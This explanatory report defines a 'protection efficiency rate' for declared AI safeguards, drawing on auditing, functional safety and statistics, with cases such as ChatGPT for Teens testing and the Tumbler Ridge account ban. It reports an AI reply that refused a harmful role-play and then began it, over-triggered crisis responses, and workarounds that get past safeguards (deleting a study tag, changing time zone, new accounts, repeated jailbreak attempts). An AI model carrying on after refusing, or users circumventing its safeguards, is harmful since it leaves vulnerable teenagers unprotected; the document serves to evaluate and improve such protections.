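# Protection Efficiency Rate: testing whether declared AI safeguards work in live use and act in time

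## What the rate measures, and how a written safeguard differs from a working one

The protection efficiency rate is the share of dangerous situations in which an AI product's declared safeguard takes effect in practice while it can still prevent the harm. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent or limit harm from an AI system, such as a chatbot's refusal to explain how to make a weapon, or a message that warns a parent. A safeguard is declared if the provider has described it in a policy, safety report, product page or court filing. No standards body or published paper appears to define a metric under this name, so this is a working definition that borrows from auditing, antivirus testing and online safety.

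A school shooting in Nashville, Tennessee, illustrates the problem. Antioch High School used software from Omnilert that watches security-camera video for guns. In *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*, Musa's report for CNN, Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said the software spots a visible gun in less than a second and sends the picture to a person for checking. He said an emergency response begins within 20 seconds in most cases, and ideally the police arrive before any shots are fired. On January 22, 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria, killed a classmate and then killed himself. The system raised no alarm about his gun, though it did raise alarms later when police officers drew their guns.

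In a statement published in full in WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, Omnilert denied that anything had malfunctioned. The school district had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras, and the only one of those in the cafeteria pointed at another part of the room. The company cited the later alarms as proof that the system worked. Antonyous Henin, a student who was shot in the arm, is suing Omnilert, and his lawyer considers the lack of an earlier alarm a failure. Both descriptions fit the facts, because the software recognised guns in front of its cameras but protected nobody in the cafeteria that day.

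### The main kinds of safeguard

A trained refusal is a safeguard built into the model. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests, so every product that uses the model includes the refusal. A filter is a separate program, often a small AI model called a classifier. An input filter checks the user's message before it reaches the main model, and an output filter checks the answer before it reaches the user. A company can add, adjust or remove a filter without changing the model, so two products that run the same model may protect their users quite differently.

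OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an assessment published under the US non-profit Common Sense Media, describes the product as a set of settings, instructions, classifiers and interface features. ChatGPT turns these on for accounts that belong, or seem to belong, to users aged 13 to 17.

Other safeguards act on the account or reach people outside the conversation. A ban prevents further answers, at least until the person opens another account, but it does nothing about those already given. In human review, a trained employee checks what the automatic detector flagged before a grave step such as calling the police. An alert notifies someone else. The system in OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* combines review and alerts. If software detects that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team reviews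 the case. If the team sees signs of acute distress, it contacts the parents by email, text message and push notification, unless they have opted out. A parent still has to read the alert and act on it, so an alert needs more lead time than a refusal, which takes effect immediately.

Stop controls apply to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by operating other software, for example by editing a company's records. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six: pausing the agent, escalating the decision to a person, narrowing the agent's permissions, modifying the action, deferring it until some condition holds, and rolling it back. Rollback differs from the others because it works after the act. It may undo all the harm from a bad database edit, but it cannot retrieve a confidential file that has already reached a stranger's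 computer.

Providers usually layer these measures, and a gap in any one of them can undo the rest. The German broadcaster DW reported that on February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, six of them at a school. According to a letter to the Canadian government from OpenAI's vice president of global policy (O'Leary, 2026), an automated system had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier, human reviewers had examined it, and OpenAI had banned it. The company did not tell the police, because it saw no credible and imminent planning. The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but the company found the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public. Nobody can know whether a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the attack.

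### Six stages between promise and protection

A safeguard has to work at six stages before it protects anyone. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers posed as teenagers and sent more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. They found a failure at each stage.

1. Declared: the provider states what the safeguard does and on what conditions. OpenAI's help page left out a condition, namely that alerts can start only about three hours after a parent and a teenager link their accounts. The company mentioned this when it reviewed a draft of the assessment, and it has since updated the page.
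2. Built: the feature exists and is capable of the job. Parents can set Quiet Hours, when the app shuts down for the teenager, but a teenager who changes the time zone on the device gets back in.
3. Switched on for this user. On accounts that gave the user's age as 19, testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days and said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged the age, yet the teen protections never came on.
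4. Triggered: the safeguard recognises the danger. On more than a dozen new accounts with linked parents, testers wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, and no parent account received an alert.
5. Carried out. One ChatGPT reply opened by refusing to role-play a person threatening to harm herself with a gun, and began the scene in the next sentence.
6. In time. On one account, alerts came three hours and three days after the first mention of a crisis, against OpenAI's target of one hour.

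It can be hard to tell from the outside which stage failed. OpenAI's delay could explain the missing alerts on new accounts that parents had linked less than three hours before, because the safeguard was not yet on. It doesn't explain the missing alerts on new accounts linked earlier. The institute concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. That may be right, but the conclusion rests on only four alerts across all the testing. OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its linking process, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). Whatever the explanation, parents would receive no alert in the first three hours.

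### Design effectiveness and operating effectiveness

Financial auditors use a distinction that helps sort these failures. They examine a company's internal controls, the routines that keep its accounts accurate, such as requiring a second manager to approve every large payment. The US standard for this work is *AS 2201* (2007), issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the audits of listed companies.

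Under the standard, an auditor tests each important control in two ways. To test design effectiveness, the auditor checks whether the control would prevent or detect serious errors or fraud if competent people operated it as prescribed. To test operating effectiveness, the auditor checks whether the control is operating as designed and whether the person performing it has the authority and competence to do so. The two-manager rule is sound in design, but it is not operating as designed if the second manager signs a week's worth of blank forms every Monday.

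Study Hours, another feature of ChatGPT for Teens, falls short on design. A parent chooses the hours in which new chats start in a tutoring mode, which gives hints instead of answers. The software puts the tag "@study" in front of each message, but the teenager can delete it. When testers did so, ChatGPT completed every assignment. OpenAI's help page accurately describes the feature as a starting setting, so however reliably it runs, it will not let a parent lock a teenager into tutoring mode. The parental alerts fall short in operation. Their procedure of detection, review and a message to the parents would help many teenagers if it ran as written, but most of the tests produced no alert.

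AS 2201 also ranks the kinds of evidence an auditor can gather, from weakest to strongest: inquiry (asking the staff), observation, inspection of documents, and re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control again. Inquiry alone is not enough to conclude that a control is effective. Testing over a longer period provides more evidence, and auditors vary their tests from year to year so that the company cannot predict them. In this ranking, a provider's assurance that its filter works counts as inquiry, and reading its published policy counts as inspection of documents. Testing the live product through an ordinary account comes closest to re-performance.

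Two of the standard's points also apply to AI. A control can be effective without working every time, because the aim is reasonable assurance, not certainty. And an auditor needs less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works. A dozen accounts that produced no alert are enough to show that explicit talk of suicide does not reliably trigger one, but far too few to estimate how often it does among all the teenagers who use ChatGPT.

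The analogy with an audit has limits. An auditor can sample a company's own list of transactions, but outsiders who test a chatbot see only the product, and nobody has a complete list of the dangerous conversations. An audit also ends in an opinion on whether the controls are effective, whereas the protection efficiency rate is a fraction.

### The working definition in full

The protection efficiency rate is the share of qualifying episodes in which the declared safeguard takes effect before the harm deadline. A qualifying episode is one in which the safeguard should act, according to its provider's own description. The harm deadline is the last moment at which the safeguard can still prevent the harm. A formula can calculate the rate from the separate stages, but applying the definition already requires some choices.

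The rate depends on what is counted. The headline in Tech Times UK set two parental alerts against 450 prompts, which suggests a success rate of under half a percent. But child psychiatrists had judged beforehand that 251 of those prompts called for crisis help, so the other 199 should not be counted. A parent also doesn't need a separate alert for each of the 251. It would be more useful to know how many separate crises the prompts made up, and how many of those led to an alert in time.

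Setting a deadline also takes judgment. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told Musa that a school shooter usually keeps the gun hidden until shortly before using it, so even a perfect detector would have almost no chance of getting someone to intervene. He is probably right about the first shot, because the deadline may fall a second or two after the gun appears, and a response that begins within 20 seconds can easily miss it. But in a shooting that lasts several minutes, the same response might save later victims. Anyone who calculates a rate therefore has to specify which harm the deadline is meant to prevent.

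The hardest choice is to judge a safeguard by the provider's own description of it. This is fair because it holds companies only to promises they made, but it also lets a company raise its rate by promising less. The Antioch shooting is not counted if Omnilert promised only to detect guns in view of a camera running its software, but it is a miss if Omnilert promised to spot a gun in the school before any shots. Similarly, the Tumbler Ridge account did not qualify for referral to the police under the criteria OpenAI applied in June 2025, but O'Leary wrote that it would under the criteria of February 2026. A published rate should therefore appear with the wording and date of the promise.

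### The nearest published measures

Antivirus testing is probably the closest comparison, because testers there also run attacks against finished products. SE Labs' *Endpoint Protection (EPS)* (2024) tests security software for business computers this way, and was certified through AMTSO, an industry body for anti-malware testing, as having followed its announced plan. Scoring such a test requires deciding how much credit to give a product for removing a malicious program that has already run. A graded rating can give less credit for this than for blocking the program at once. The protection efficiency rate instead gives full credit if the product removes the program before it steals or destroys anything, and no credit otherwise.

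Online platforms publish many safety figures, but few resemble the protection efficiency rate. The World Economic Forum's *Making a Difference* (2024), by a coalition of platforms, regulators and civil-society groups, sorts digital-safety metrics into impact (what users experience), risk (what makes harm more likely) and process (how well the protective systems work). It found no agreed, comparable metrics. The published figures mostly covered internal moderation, such as content removed, action against accounts, and appeals. A count of removals has no denominator, so it doesn't show whether a platform that took down a million posts missed ten thousand others or ten million. The protection efficiency rate is a process metric that includes this denominator.

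The Forum also warns of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A company could raise its rate by sending alerts about everything, so the rate needs to be paired with the false activation rate, the share of harmless episodes in which the safeguard acts anyway. For example, ChatGPT offered crisis help in response to 27 of 30 prompts about attention-deficit disorder where the Youth AI Safety Institute's experts saw no need for it.

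Tallam proposes "mediation coverage" as one of four properties that a control system for AI agents should always have. It extends complete mediation, an old computer security principle under which a system checks every access to every object. Tallam's design checks the agent at seven points, from when it forms a plan to when the system writes the audit record. Full coverage means that a check is present wherever the agent might act, but it doesn't guarantee that the check reaches the right decision.

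Tallam's other relevant idea is foreclosure, which means leaving a threat no way to take effect. A malicious instruction hidden in a document may well change an agent's plan, but the agent cannot carry out the plan if it requires authority the agent lacks. The share of threats that a system forecloses would be close to a protection efficiency rate for agents. So far, Tallam has argued for foreclosure from the design's structure, across seven threats and five example workflows, and has measured only the core of the decision software. Tallam has not yet tested the whole system on a benchmark with live agents.

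## Theory: how coverage, detection, action and time combine into one rate

The protection efficiency rate is the product of four smaller rates. Coverage is the share of qualifying episodes in which the safeguard is present and switched on. The detection rate is the share of covered episodes that the safeguard recognises as dangerous, and the action rate is the share of detected episodes in which the declared action follows. Timeliness is the share of those actions that take effect before the harm deadline. So:

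protection efficiency rate = coverage × detection rate × action rate × timeliness

Each rate is conditional on the stage before it, so its denominator includes only the episodes that reached its stage. With these denominators, the formula is the chain rule of probability, so it is exact.

Suppose a company promises that its chatbot will alert a trusted contact when a user is in danger of suicide, and testers stage 100 episodes in which the promise should apply.

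| Stage | Episodes left | Rate at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| The promise applies | 100 | |
| The safeguard is on | 95 | 95% (coverage) |
| The software recognises the danger | 76 | 80% (detection rate) |
| An alert goes out | 68 | 89% (action rate) |
| The alert arrives in time | 48 | 71% (timeliness) |

The protection efficiency rate is 48%, although no stage falls below 70%. The company could truthfully advertise 80% detection, and many readers would mistake that for the level of protection. The breakdown also helps the company choose what to fix. If every alert arrived in time, the rate would rise to 68%. Switching the safeguard on for the five users who lack it would raise the rate only to about 51%, assuming they fared like the rest.

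Health researchers do the same arithmetic for medicines that work well but reach few patients. Littrell, Miller and colleagues (2013), in *Documenting malaria case management coverage in Zambia*, followed children under five from fever to cure. Families took 55% of feverish children to an appropriate provider. Providers tested 71% of their feverish patients for malaria and prescribed the recommended drug to 86% of those who tested positive, and 73% of carers understood how to give it. Multiplying these rates gives 25%, even though the researchers assumed the drug was 100% effective. The largest loss came at the first step, before children reached an appropriate provider. *malERA*, a research agenda for eliminating malaria, uses the term "effectiveness decay" for such losses. Even an excellent crisis alert can lose most of its value at the first step if the people who need it use accounts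 that don't have it.

### Rates from different tests

Littrell and colleagues took their first rate from a household survey and the others from a survey of clinics. This is a reasonable method when nobody can follow the same children throughout, but the resulting estimate can be wrong if the two groups differ.

Suppose that 50 of 100 episodes contain explicit threats and 50 contain veiled ones. The software detects all the explicit threats, but people make them late, so only 20 of those 50 alerts arrive in time. Veiled threats come early. The software detects only 10 of them, but all 10 alerts arrive in time. The true rate is therefore 30%. Suppose one team measures detection and gets 60%, while another triggers alerts by hand in all 100 episodes to see how many would arrive in time. The second team gets 70%, because it also counts timely alerts for the 40 veiled threats that the software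 would have missed. Multiplying the two results gives 42%, which is 12 percentage points too high.

Specialists in guarding nuclear sites have also faced this problem. John Matter's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a chapter of a training course from Sandia National Laboratories, defines effectiveness as the probability that guards interrupt an intruder, multiplied by the probability that they then stop the intruder for good. Both probabilities should come from the same scenario. The course describes multiplying the results of two separate models as "now-discredited", but uses this method in its classroom exercises because full simulations are impractical there. The safest way to evaluate an AI safeguard is to follow each episode from beginning to end and count the successes. The four rates then help locate where the other episodes failed.

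### Timeliness and the time left before harm

Let R be the time the safeguard takes to have its effect, and L the time left before the harm deadline. Timeliness is the probability that R is no longer than L, among the episodes in which the safeguard acts:

timeliness = P(R ≤ L | acted)

Engineers who build emergency shutdown systems call L the process safety time, though they disagree somewhat about when it starts. According to EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a short definition from an engineering users' association, it starts when something fails in the process and ends when the hazardous event would occur without the safety function. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, starts it later, when the process crosses the threshold that triggers the shutdown, because it may be impossible to tell when the original fault began.

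In a chatbot conversation, the clock could start at the first worrying message or when the software flags the account. Either works as long as R and L have the same starting point. Suppose the first message comes at noon, the flag at 2:00, the deadline at 2:30 and the alert at 2:40. A company that measures its response from the flag (40 minutes) and the time available from the first message (150 minutes) will conclude that it acted well before the deadline, but the alert was ten minutes late.

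A median response time can't replace this probability. Suppose every response takes 30 minutes, and the time left to act is ten minutes in 45 of 100 episodes and three hours in the other 55. The median time left is three hours, well above the response time, yet 45 responses come too late.

Complete lists of response times and deadlines are not enough to work out how many alerts arrive in time unless each response time is paired with its deadline. Suppose half the alerts take ten minutes and half take an hour, while half the users have 20 minutes left and half have two hours. If reviewers handle the urgent cases first, every alert arrives in time. If the quick alerts all go to the users with two hours left, half of the alerts are late. So even if OpenAI always meets its one-hour target for parental alerts, some may still arrive too late.

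Nuclear power has the same difficulty with its control-room crews, who must finish certain tasks before an accident gets worse. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*, a 2024 conference paper from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, warns that a single figure for the time a task requires can hide the risk from differences between crews and plant conditions. It proposes combining the full distributions of time required and time available instead. The same laboratory asked experts how to estimate both, in work funded by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

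Engineers prefer to plan for the worst case when designing equipment. *The Importance of Time*, an article by the chip maker Analog Devices, explains that designers add up the guaranteed maximum response time of every component. It also quotes a standard under which measurements are used only to check that this sum is plausible. An automatic filter might come with a guaranteed maximum, but a team of human reviewers can't offer one, so measurement is probably the best evidence available for alerts that depend on people.

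Dearden also discusses a rule of thumb that the response should take less than half the process safety time. The spare half allows for valves that stick and sensors that slow down with age. Human review can slow down much faster. If a growing queue makes a 30-minute response 10% longer each month, the response will pass an hour in the eighth month.

### The last useful moment to detect danger

Perhaps the closest precedent for the whole calculation comes from physical security. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) presents a method for estimating the probability that a security system responds in time to interrupt an intruder. A later description from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA, 2014) divides this into three probabilities: that a sensor raises the alarm, that a guard interprets it correctly and contacts the response force, and that the force arrives before the intruder has finished.

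Matter's course adds the idea of a critical detection point, the last sensor on the intruder's route that still leaves the guards enough time to arrive. Sensors beyond it add nothing to the probability of interruption, even if they work perfectly.

The same reasoning applies to a long conversation. Suppose a user will come to harm after two hours, and an alert needs 45 minutes to reach someone who can help. Only a flag in the first 75 minutes is early enough. If the user sends worrying messages at 0, 30, 60, 90 and 110 minutes, and the software has an independent 30% chance of flagging each one, it has an 83% chance of flagging the conversation at all (1 − 0.7⁵) but only a 66% chance of flagging it in time (1 − 0.7³). If alerts reached someone within 30 minutes, a flag on the fourth message would also be early enough, without any change to the detector.

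### Episodes in which the safeguard never acted

An episode without an alert has no response time, so it is left out of any average of response times, which makes the average look better than it should. If testers watched until the deadline, they can count the episode as a failure in the protection efficiency rate without needing a response time.

Response times are harder to analyze when observation ends early. Such a time is censored, meaning testers know only that it was longer than the time they watched. Suppose ten test accounts send the same crisis messages. Two receive an alert after one hour, and one receives an alert after three hours. Testers stop watching three others after two hours and the remaining four after a full day, without seeing an alert for any of the seven.

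The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for survival times, includes each account for as long as it was observed. At one hour, two of ten accounts receive an alert, which leaves 80% without one. Observation of three more accounts ends before the three-hour mark. At three hours, one of the five accounts still under observation receives an alert, so the share without one falls by a fifth, to 64%. An estimated 36% of accounts therefore get an alert within three hours. Counting the three short observations as failures would give 30%, and discarding them would give 43%.

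Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, applied this method to AI agents that could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or hold out for a larger one. They treated agents that held out to the end as censored at step 20. They also reported the restricted mean survival time, which is the average time without the event within a fixed window. In the example with ten accounts, this average is about 16 of the first 24 hours.

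The method assumes that the decision to stop watching an account is unrelated to the chance of an alert. If testers give up on accounts where an alert seems unlikely, the estimate will be too high. Harm also needs separate treatment, because an alert that has not come by the deadline can no longer be in time, so the episode counts as a failure rather than a censored success.

In real cases, L can be unknowable. When an alert leads someone to prevent a suicide, nobody finds out how much time was left. In a staged test, testers can write the deadline into the script beforehand.

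### Silent failures between tests

Functional safety engineering deals with equipment such as the valve that shuts when a tank is about to overflow. Its central measure is the probability of failure on demand. In the university lecture notes *TPK4120*, Vatn (2022) defines a demand as an event or condition that requires the safety function to act, which is much the same as a qualifying episode. For an AI safeguard, the probability of failure on demand from all causes would be 1 minus the protection efficiency rate.

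The international standard IEC 61508 sorts safety functions that face infrequent demands into four integrity levels. The least strict requires an average failure probability below 10%, and the strictest requires one below 0.01%. The alert in the worked example fails on 52% of demands, so it would not qualify for any of the levels. However, suicidal intent is much harder to detect than the level of liquid in a tank.

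Some failures are silent. An update might break the link between a chatbot's detector and the service that sends its emails, and nobody would notice, because a broken alert looks just like a day without a crisis. Suppose such failures occur at a constant rate λ, and that a test at regular intervals of length τ finds and repairs them. Right after a test, the probability that the safeguard is down is zero. It then climbs in nearly a straight line to about λτ just before the next test, so on average it is half that:

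average probability of failure on demand ≈ λτ ÷ 2

With one silent failure every two years, λ is 0.5 per year. Quarterly tests then give 0.5 × 0.25 ÷ 2, or about 6%, and monthly tests give about 2%. The exact formula, 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ)) ÷ (λτ), gives almost the same values. With annual tests, the approximation is less accurate, giving 25% instead of 21%.

Lundteigen and Rausand note in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that the result can also be read as the average share of time the function is down. This reading suits a chatbot better because the low-demand measure is meant for systems that face at most about one demand a year, and a popular chatbot may face many in an hour. If dangerous episodes arrive evenly over time, a safeguard that is down 6% of the time will miss 6% of them, and these misses should be counted under coverage.

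The approximation assumes that the test finds every silent failure. Brissaud and Oliveira (2015), in *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand*, allow for tests that find only 90% or 70% of them, with the rest discovered only when a real demand occurs. If monthly tests catch 90% of the failures and only a complete overhaul every two years catches the others, the average rises from 2% to about 7%. A monthly check would have this weakness if it tested whether the detector flags a test message but not whether an email arrives.

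Blind spots need a different approach. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a 2026 paper on applying safety engineering to AI, distinguishes the random failures of hardware from the systematic failures of software. A detector that cannot recognise a threat in Welsh fails on every such threat, not just 2% of the time, however often someone confirms that it is running. Vatn mentions PDS, an industrial method that accounts for systematic failures with a separate term that does not depend on testing. For AI safeguards, this term is likely to be larger than the one for random failures, and it belongs under the detection rate.

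Shared blind spots also limit what a company gains by adding layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, a 2025 paper on correlated failures, calculates that in the optimistic case where ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. But two filters trained on the same examples may well miss the same slang. If both miss the same 5% of requests, their joint failure rate is at least 5%, however rarely each fails on everything else. Lundteigen and Rausand give an industrial example with three identical components, two of which must work. When a tenth of failures affect all three at once, those shared failures make up about 87% of the system's total probability of failure.

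### Repeated attempts

A safeguard that rarely fails may still let through someone who keeps trying. If each attempt gets through with probability p, and attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 2% failure chance and 50 attempts, this is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The attack success rate, the share of deliberate attempts that succeed, is then 2% per attempt but 64% per attacker who makes 50 attempts, and anyone publishing the rate should say which one it is.

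Independence is a strong assumption. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) studies how many answers a language model gives to a prompt until one is unsafe. If the answers are independent, this number follows a geometric distribution with an average of 1 ÷ p, or 50 tries in this example. But a regenerated answer may depend on earlier ones, and an attacker who learns from each refusal and revises the prompt should do better than 64%. If instead 2% of prompts always get through and the rest never do, sending one prompt 50 times is no more likely to work than sending it once.

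Account bans also lower the result, because they reduce n. A ban after five attempts would lower it from 64% to about 10%, at least for attackers who don't open another account.

Rare failures are easy to miss in testing. In an example from Davidov and colleagues, an unsafe answer has a probability of one in a million, so a tester who samples ten answers will almost certainly not see it. Their method predicts a number of answers that should, with a chosen level of confidence, all be safe. It allows one answer to depend on another, but the tester has to decide how many answers to sample for each prompt before seeing any.

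### Uncertainty in a measured rate

A test of 100 episodes is only a sample. For 48 successes in 100 independent episodes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 58%. A rival product that scored 55% in a similar test might be no better.

The usual 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). It works well enough when p is near 50% but is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If a safeguard passes every test, the interval has zero width, as if the test had proved it perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of evaluations with known true rates and found that, with 100 questions, the usual interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 100% and keeps some width even when every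 test passes.

When a test has no failures in n independent episodes, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate at roughly 3 ÷ n. The rule comes from setting the probability of seeing no failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 0.05 and solving for the failure rate p. A perfect score in 100 episodes is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 episodes without a failure. Even a 3% failure rate leaves a large risk from someone who tries repeatedly, because 50 independent attempts have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

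All of this assumes that episodes are independent, but testers often write ten versions of one scenario or send many prompts from one account. If an alert depends on the account's history, as the Youth AI Safety Institute suspected of ChatGPT's parental alerts, a tester learns far less from 50 prompts sent from one account than from one prompt sent from each of 50 accounts.

Statisticians call such groups clusters. With equal clusters of m episodes and a correlation ρ between outcomes in the same cluster, the effective sample size is n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ). Suppose the 100 episodes are ten versions each of ten scenarios, with a correlation of 0.5. The effective sample size is then about 18, and the interval around 48% widens to roughly 27% to 69%. The effect can be larger. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, cites earlier work in which standard errors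 that allowed for clustering were more than three times as large as those that ignored it. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the standard correction for clusters gives poor intervals when there are few data, so testers usually gain more from adding scenarios than from adding versions.

### False activations

In Vatn's notes, the two main functions of a safety system are to act when a demand occurs and not to act when there is none. Engineers record unnecessary shutdowns as a separate rate, which corresponds to an AI safeguard's false activation rate.

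Even a small false activation rate matters, because harmless conversations vastly outnumber dangerous ones. If 100 out of a million conversations are dangerous, a detector with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false activation rate will flag 80 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags will be correct. If human reviewers can check 2,000 cases a day, they will need about five days to check them all, and most of the 80 people will probably get help too late.

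Raising one of the four rates can lower another. A more sensitive detector raises the detection rate but also lengthens the queue, which lowers timeliness, so the protection efficiency rate may fall. Testers who try the detector without the queue will miss this. The formula also leaves out some of the harm, such as when parents stop opening the messages after several false alarms.

### Comparison with no safeguard

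A timely alert does not always prevent the harm, and some dangerous episodes would have ended safely without one. Vaccine trials use a measure that takes account of both:

relative reduction = 1 − (harm rate with protection ÷ harm rate without)

*Vaccine efficacy* (Froda and Larribe, 2021) explains the measure with two groups of 10,000 people, one vaccinated and one unvaccinated. If 20 unvaccinated people and 8 vaccinated people fall ill, the efficacy is 1 − 8/20, or 60%. Fewer than one in a thousand vaccinated people fall ill in this example, so 60% efficacy doesn't mean that 40% of vaccinated people will fall ill.

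In the worked example, suppose 50 of 100 episodes would end in harm without the alert. The alert arrives in time in 48% of episodes, and a timely alert prevents three quarters of the harm that would have followed. If the timely alerts are spread evenly over the more and less dangerous episodes, the relative reduction in harm is 48% × 75%, or 36%, and 32 episodes still end in harm. The protection efficiency rate measures whether the company did what it promised, while the relative reduction measures how much of the harm this prevented. A chatbot could refuse every request for dangerous instructions and still reduce harm very little if the people it refuses find the same instructions elsewhere.

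However, the relative measure needs a comparison group. Vaccine researchers randomly assign people to a vaccine or a placebo, but few people would accept an experiment that switched off a suicide alert for half the users. Comparing users before and after a launch is easier to defend, though other changes over the same period may affect the result.

The mix of people affects both measures. In one of Froda and Larribe's examples, a vaccine has an efficacy of 50% in old people and 70% in young people. The combined figure is 60% when the groups are the same size and 65% when three quarters of the people are young. Similarly, if a chatbot's detector works best in English, its protection rate could rise just because more of its users began to write in English.

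### Severity

A single rate gives every qualifying episode equal weight. For example, two products might each be tested on 90 episodes of bullying and 10 of suicidal crisis. Product A protects the user in all 90 bullying episodes and in none of the crises. Product B protects the user in 80 bullying episodes and all 10 crises. Both score 90%, but hardly anyone would call them equally safe.

This objection is right about the single number, but it doesn't rule out the method. One reply is to weight each episode by the severity of the harm. If a crisis counts 100 times as much as an episode of bullying, A scores 8% and B 99%. But somebody has to choose the weights. If a crisis counts only ten times as much, A scores 47%, which looks mediocre instead of disastrous. A company that chose its own weights could therefore make a bad product look tolerable.

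The other reply is to publish a separate rate for each level of harm, which industrial practice supports. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes how the integrity levels of IEC 61508 tie the target failure probability to the consequences of a dangerous failure, so a function that protects lives has to meet a stricter target than one that protects a pump. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, a 2026 paper that compares reliability measures, treats failure probability, event rate and expected severity as three separate quantities to assess. On that view, a weighted score measures something different from the plain rate and can't replace it.

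Separate rates also better measure protection against deliberate attackers, who look for the weakest point. Matter's course rates a nuclear site by its most vulnerable route, not by the average over all routes. If a filter stops 95% of dangerous text requests but only 20% of dangerous image requests, an attacker will soon switch to images, so the 20% rate is the relevant one.

Separate rates are therefore better as the main result, and a weighted score can be added if its weights are public. Separate rates need more data, though, and the ones that matter most will often be the least certain. For example, Product B's perfect record in ten crises is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 26%.

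## Document reviews: what providers declare and what can be checked

The protection efficiency rate measures a safeguard against its provider's own description, so testers must first find that description. Without it, they can still check whether a chatbot gives dangerous answers, but they can't tell which episodes qualify or what action to wait for. A written promise also lets researchers compare a chatbot's stated policy with its answers, and it gives regulators something to enforce.

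For catastrophic harm, the main declarations are frontier safety frameworks, which are company policies for identifying, assessing and limiting the gravest risks from the most capable ("frontier") models. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, developers committed to publishing these frameworks. Twelve companies have done so, but another six that made the commitment had not when SaferAI, a non-profit, carried out its review.

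### Scores for twelve safety frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2026), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest (34%) and Cohere lowest (8%), with a median of 18%. The team concluded that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them. The criteria are deliberately demanding, but a company that matched the best existing framework on every criterion would score 54%, so most could do much better by adopting what other frameworks already contain.

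Each criterion has a checklist and a scale of seven levels: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 25% for partial coverage with few details, and 50% for a structured approach with important gaps. A commitment worded as "we may consider" scores lower than one worded as "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

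OpenAI scored 33% overall, the average of its scores for identifying risks (32%), analysing them (28%), "risk treatment" (38%) and governance (35%). The risk treatment score is the average of 37% for mitigation and 39% for monitoring. Mitigation combines the scores for security, measures against loss of control, and safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse scored 40%, based on 50% for how precisely it describes the measures (weighted 60%) and 25% for proof that they are sufficient (weighted 40%).

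The total therefore measures how much a company has committed to on paper. Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't mean that its safeguards stop 34% of attacks or work better than those of Google DeepMind, which scored 20%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may underrate a company that does more than it publishes and overrate one that breaks its commitments. For example, xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that normally contains them. Companies can also score points for having a process, even if it is badly designed.

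Rankings depend on what reviewers assess. SaferAI gave Meta 21%, slightly more than Google DeepMind, but another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it assessed more than the frameworks. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that it ranked third with 24%. It disclosed this and published its reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them.

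No company scored above 10% for setting numerical thresholds for its safeguards against misuse, and this matters more than the total scores for calculating a protection rate. Such a threshold might require that fewer than 1% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) succeed. Without a threshold, a tester can measure how often jailbreaks succeed but can't say whether that rate breaks a company's promise. Companies describe their security against model theft more precisely, probably because they can borrow from established cybersecurity practice.

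### The evidence OpenAI might collect

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), one of the stronger documents, tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in one of them needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI the highest score, 75%, for describing in words what its safeguards against misuse should achieve.

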